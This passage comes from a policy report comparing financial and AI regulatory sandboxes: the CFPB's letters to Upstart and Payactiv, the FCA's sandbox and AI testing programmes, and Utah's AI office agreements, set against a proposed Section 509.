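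The arrangement had also grown too large to be an ordinary test. Upstart's bank partners made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021, 26 times as many loans as the car-loan bank's entire trial would have applicants.

The CFPB's *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) also criticizes the letters' effect on competition. Upstart became a market leader after receiving its first letter, which outside observers appeared to treat as an endorsement, and went public about two weeks after receiving its second. This suggests that the letters helped Upstart, but a company with a better model might have grown just as fast without them.

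The CFPB had a stronger case against Payactiv, which lets workers draw their pay early. In December 2020, Payactiv received a sandbox approval stating that its product was not "credit" under the Truth in Lending Act. No other company in its market had one. The bureau later found evidence that Payactiv was using the approval in its marketing to suggest that the bureau endorsed the product. When the bureau said in June 2022 that it might end the approval, Payactiv asked it to do so, and the bureau agreed.

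### The CFPB's changing policies

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) counts ten no-action letters and similar orders from the bureau's Office of Innovation, which opened during the first Trump administration. The policies behind them changed with the bureau's leadership.

| Date | What the CFPB did |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Adopted its first no-action letter policy |
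| September 2019 | Broadened the letters and added two sandboxes, one for approvals like Payactiv's and one for testing disclosures |
| September 2022 | Let the letter and approval policies expire; kept the disclosure sandbox |
| January 2025 | Issued stricter versions of the two expired policies |
| May 2025 | Withdrew the stricter versions |

In 2022 the bureau said the policies had failed to promote innovation that helped consumers and had not been transparent enough. When the policies expired, the Independent Community Bankers of America, a trade group for small banks, noted that it had supported them (ICBA, 2022).

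The January 2025 versions directly addressed the problems with Upstart and Payactiv. An applicant had to show that its product served an unmet consumer need, and wider access to the product was not enough. The bureau would post each application for 60 days of public comment and invite competitors to apply for the same relief. It would refuse firms that had faced an enforcement action under consumer finance law in the previous five years. A firm could not advertise its approval, which would end automatically if the firm materially changed its product without permission.

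Those rules lasted four months. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both policies along with 65 other documents. The acting director, Russell Vought, said the bureau would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, and that it needed less guidance because it was cutting enforcement. Firms have less reason to seek a no-action promise from a regulator that plans little enforcement, at least until its leadership changes.

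The notice does not list the disclosure sandbox that the CFPB's *Policy to Encourage Trial Disclosure Programs* (2019) created, so the sandbox appears to have remained in force in 2026. It rests on a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform law passed after the 2008 crisis, that lets a firm test its own version of a required consumer disclosure for a limited time. The bureau may exempt the firm from the usual requirement during the trial. The bank that wanted to replace the specific reasons Regulation B requires with an online tool might already be able to apply under this law, if the CFPB accepted that an adverse action notice is a disclosure the section covers.

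This history supports the argument that lenders need relief that outlasts a change of director. The Congressional Research Service suggests that writing sandboxes into law could make them more stable, though Section 509 would still let each agency set most of the conditions.

### The British sandbox

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how British financial firms treat their customers, opened its sandbox in 2016. By 2020, 57 countries had a total of 73 financial technology sandboxes, according to a World Bank count cited by the Congressional Research Service. Many borrowed from the British model.

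To enter the FCA's regulatory sandbox, a firm must show that its idea is genuinely new, benefits consumers and is ready to test, and explain why it needs the sandbox. The *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) recorded 146 applications for the first two rounds, and the FCA accepted 50 of them.

Many applicants were start-ups with no licence, so the main help they received was a restricted licence that covered only the test. The FCA can also give individual guidance, promise not to take action over a test that keeps to its terms, or waive one of its own rules, though it cannot waive an Act of Parliament.

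The British law on waivers is stricter than Section 509. The FCA may waive a rule only if following it would be unduly burdensome for the firm or would not achieve the rule's purpose. The waiver also must not harm the FCA's objectives, which include protecting consumers. None of Section 509's five standards concerns whether the waived rule was achieving its purpose.

When the FCA designed the sandbox in 2015, it considered accepting only customers who had given informed consent, as in a clinical trial, which would have met the ACLU's complaint about people being used as guinea pigs. It also considered making firms cover every loss. It chose instead to agree on disclosure, protection and compensation separately for each test. For example, companies that used digital currencies to send money abroad had to promise refunds if the money went missing, and human advisers checked automated investment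 advice.

The FCA judged the early results mostly by how the firms did. About 90% of those that finished testing in the first round were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had attracted investment during or after their tests. Firms that pass a selection process might have done well anyway, so it's unclear from these figures how much the sandbox helped.

*Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), a Bank for International Settlements working paper by Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, addresses part of that problem. Firms entered the sandbox in successive rounds, so the paper compares early entrants with firms that entered later and were still waiting. These two groups are more alike than accepted and rejected applicants would be.

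Entering the sandbox increased the capital a firm raised over the following two years by about 15%, and its chance of raising any by about 50%. The researchers found signs that the sandbox reduced regulatory costs and gave investors information they would otherwise have lacked. In a later version of the paper, they also found that firms in the sandbox were more likely to survive and obtain patents.

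This is good evidence that a sandbox can help start-ups, but funding doesn't measure how customers fare. Investors back firms they expect to be profitable, and a lender can profit from fees its borrowers don't notice. Investors may also take admission to a sandbox as a sign of official approval, which is close to what the CFPB complained about with Upstart. The result also has limited relevance to an established American bank, which would not be looking for its first investors.

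### Britain's AI testing programmes

In 2025 the FCA added two programmes for AI. The Supercharged Sandbox, which it set up with the chipmaker Nvidia, gives firms computing power and data for early experiments. AI Live Testing is for firms that are closer to using a system on real customers. Its first group, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, with projects in areas such as financial advice and complaint handling. The FCA opened another round for 2026.

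Unlike Section 509, these programmes start from the FCA's stated view that its existing rules can cover AI. The FCA has said it does not plan special ones, so it helps firms work out how to comply. Large banks joined though they were offered only this help, which suggests that much of the demand for AI sandboxes is for a regulator's advice. American agencies could give such advice without a waiver. The FCA's early announcements describe the participants and their plans but give no results for customers.

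### Utah's AI office

Utah's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act created an office that can sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements with companies. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, with one possible extension of the same length. It must limit the number and type of users and set out safeguards. It can reduce fines, give the company time to fix a violation before facing a penalty, and specify when the company must compensate users.

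The office had signed only a handful of agreements by January 2026, and the best known are in health care. One early agreement was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. The office studied such chatbots at the same time, and its work contributed to a 2025 state law that restricts how their makers can use people's data and requires the chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Supporters of Section 509 hope regulators will learn from trials in this way, and in this case the state learned that it needed a new rule.

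Another agreement lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for common medicines without a doctor deciding each time. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI works alone. The agreement excludes controlled drugs. In this case, a rule clearly prevented the use of AI because it required a human to do the job, and the state relaxed that rule in stages.

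The programme is a limited guide to how Section 509 would work, because a small state office negotiated each agreement and was free to refuse. A federal agency with hundreds of applications, a deadline and a duty to approve might be less careful.

### How the programmes compare

| | Section 509 | Upstart's letters | UK sandbox | Utah's AI office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator can relax | Regulations of the six agencies | CFPB enforcement of credit discrimination law; from 2020, also of unfair-practices law | The FCA's own rules | Enforcement of state law |
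| Size limits | No fixed cap | 1.3 million loans in 2021 | Agreed for each test | Required in each agreement |
| Customer notice | Not required | Absent from the borrower disclosures Upstart listed | Agreed for each test | Agreed case by case |
| Compensation | No provision | Absent from the safeguards Upstart listed | Agreed for each test | Terms set in each agreement |
| Publication of names | Not required; banned in reports to Congress | Yes | Yes | Yes |
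| Default approval | Yes, if an extended deadline passes | No | No | No |

Section 509 is the only one of the four that approves applications by default, and the only one under which the public might never learn who took part. The CFPB's letters show that little may be done about notice and compensation when nobody insists on them.

The record on innovation somewhat favours supporters. The British sandbox helped firms raise money, and Utah's prescription agreement allowed a service that the ordinary rules did not. Upstart's experience is weaker evidence because its model existed before the letters and remained in use after they ended.

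There is less evidence about harm. Opponents who predict disaster should take into account that none of these programmes has a documented case of large losses to customers. But a borrower who was wrongly refused would rarely know it, and the regulators mostly counted firms, approvals and investment. Even the Upstart figures don't cover what happened after people got their loans. The company did estimate that its borrowers' credit scores rose by almost 15 points after three years of payments, but that average left out everyone who defaulted. A regulator would most need to follow those borrowers, because the model's main benefit was lending to people whom other lenders refused.
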